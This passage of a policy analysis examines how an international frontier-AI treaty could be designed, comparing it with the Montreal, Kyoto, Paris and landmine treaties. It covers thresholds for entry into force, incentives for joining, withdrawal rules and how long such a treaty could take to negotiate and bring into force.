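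These shares are uncertain. They resemble a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, whose data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and governments and companies may hide some of the largest sites. The shares also depend on whether the treaty counts a data centre, such as an American company's site in the Gulf, towards the owner's country or the host. Moderate errors would not remove the American veto at 55%, because the American lead is so large, but they could easily change China's position near 85%. The Paris negotiators avoided later arguments by using figures that states had reported by the day the text was adopted. An AI treaty could attach a table of figures fixed in the same way.

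A state can also gain a veto when another refuses to join. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by states with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States, with 36%, refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining 64% could meet the threshold only with Russia's 17%. Russia ratified more than three years later, after the EU had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. If an AI treaty had an 80% threshold and the United States ratified but China stayed out, several medium-sized hosts of data centres could bargain in the same way.

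A two-stage start would reduce these problems. The general duties, the secretariat and incident reporting could begin after, say, 20 ratifications. Limits on training could begin once the parties hosted 90% of AI computing power. The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on refrigerant gases works much like this. It took effect in 2019 after 20 ratifications, but its restrictions on trade with non-parties start in 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified. No state would have to restrain its AI developers while a major rival remained free of the limits. The two powers could still block the limits, as they can in practice under any rule, but they could not stop the other states from building the institutions.

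### Giving states a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol offered poorer countries money, and countries that stayed out risked losing trade. China and India did not join at first, because substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals cost more and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to meet the limits.

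The Montreal Protocol's trade rules penalized states for staying out. From 1990, parties could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it already met the protocol's requirements. This exemption made it easier to defend the rules as protection for the ozone layer against charges of disguised protectionism. Every UN member had joined by 2009, though nobody can say exactly how much the money, the trade rules and the falling price of substitutes each contributed.

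Financial support would also work well for AI. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, while most others put safety first. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. A convention could give its parties access to both if they reported incidents and licensed large data centres. Zambia's abstention in November suggests that practical support could also win votes.

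The Montreal Protocol's trade limits would work less well for AI. The protocol could not enter into force until its parties accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so outsiders depended on the parties for supplies and customers. In AI, the main supplier, the United States, would be an outsider. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. That condition could influence companies that want European customers, but it could not deprive the United States of anything as vital as the models and chips that Europe buys from it.

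American companies may have more influence on their government than foreign threats do. In 1986 the main American industry group for CFCs, which had long opposed regulation, accepted the need for international limits, partly because it preferred one rule for everybody to a national law that would bind only American producers. Altman's and Amodei's requests for common standards resemble the industry group's shift. The chemical companies, however, expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. A frontier developer has no substitute to sell if a treaty stops its next model, so its support may weaken once negotiators propose a limit.

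The strongest incentive for the United States or China to join would be limits on the other. An American president might accept limits that verifiably slowed China, and China might accept them in return for access to chips. A fund or a market ban run by other states could not replace that exchange.

### When a member leaves

An American signature would not guarantee lasting membership. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements. They included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, and the scientific panel on climate change that inspired many proposals for an AI panel. The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January, a year after giving notice. It still owed about $260 million in dues, according to press reports. Its second departure from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27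 January. It is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December.

These cases include treaties and memberships, and both binding and advisory work, so a softer instrument would not have kept the United States in. Legal form did delay withdrawal. Under the landmine treaty, which is stricter than most, a state at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains a party until the war ends. This rule may have encouraged the five countries on NATO's eastern edge to leave while still at peace.

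An AI convention could require two years' notice of withdrawal and end a departing state's benefits on the day it gave notice. The state would lose access to chips, shared test results and markets while its own duties continued. However, some governments will not join a treaty that they cannot leave quickly. The "supreme interests" withdrawal clause in arms control treaties exists for this reason, and usually requires only three to six months' notice.

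Drafters also have to decide what happens to the remaining parties when a state leaves. If the United States left a treaty that limited training, the other parties would still be bound by the limits while three-quarters of the world's largest AI systems were exempt. The treaty could suspend the training limits automatically if the parties' share of computing power fell below the level that had triggered them. This would reassure states considering joining, but it would let one government suspend the limits for everyone by leaving. The reporting duties and the secretariat should continue in any case, since they would be most useful if a race resumed.

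### How long it would take

The table shows how long five treaties took from the decision to negotiate to entry into force. The last column shows how many times the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle would double in that time. It uses the UN panel's finding, as reported by Tanner and colleagues, that this size doubles roughly every four to seven months.

| Treaty | Decision to negotiate | Adoption | Entry into force | Total | Doublings at the current pace of AI |
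|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2.4 years | 4 to 7 |
| UN climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3.3 years | 6 to 10 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3.8 years | 6 to 11 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.9 years | 8 to 15 |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement | June 2015 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 10.6 years | 18 to 32 |

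Even if an AI treaty moved as fast as the landmine treaty and AI improved at the slower rate, agents that could do one day's work when talks began could do about sixteen days' work when the treaty took effect. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the highest figures in the table are too far from present experience to mean much. The treaties are also among the successes. The law of the sea convention, one of Balakrishnan's two models, took effect 24 years after the decision to call a conference, and the nuclear test ban treaty has never taken effect.

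The landmine treaty, the fastest on the list, left out the major military powers, and the climate convention contained few firm duties. Those omissions made agreement easier, but a frontier AI treaty that includes both leading powers and sets real limits would not have that advantage. If the General Assembly decided to start negotiations in December 2027, during the session in which it reviews the panel and the Dialogue, a convention would enter into force in May 2030 at the landmine treaty's pace, or in November 2032 at the Paris Agreement's.

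States could save some of that time by applying parts of the treaty provisionally as soon as they signed. Incident reporting would be the easiest part to start with, since it needs no new inspectors and many of the states and companies involved have already asked for it. Training limits would be much harder to apply provisionally, because a government might have to restrain its companies before its parliament had voted and before any rival had ratified.
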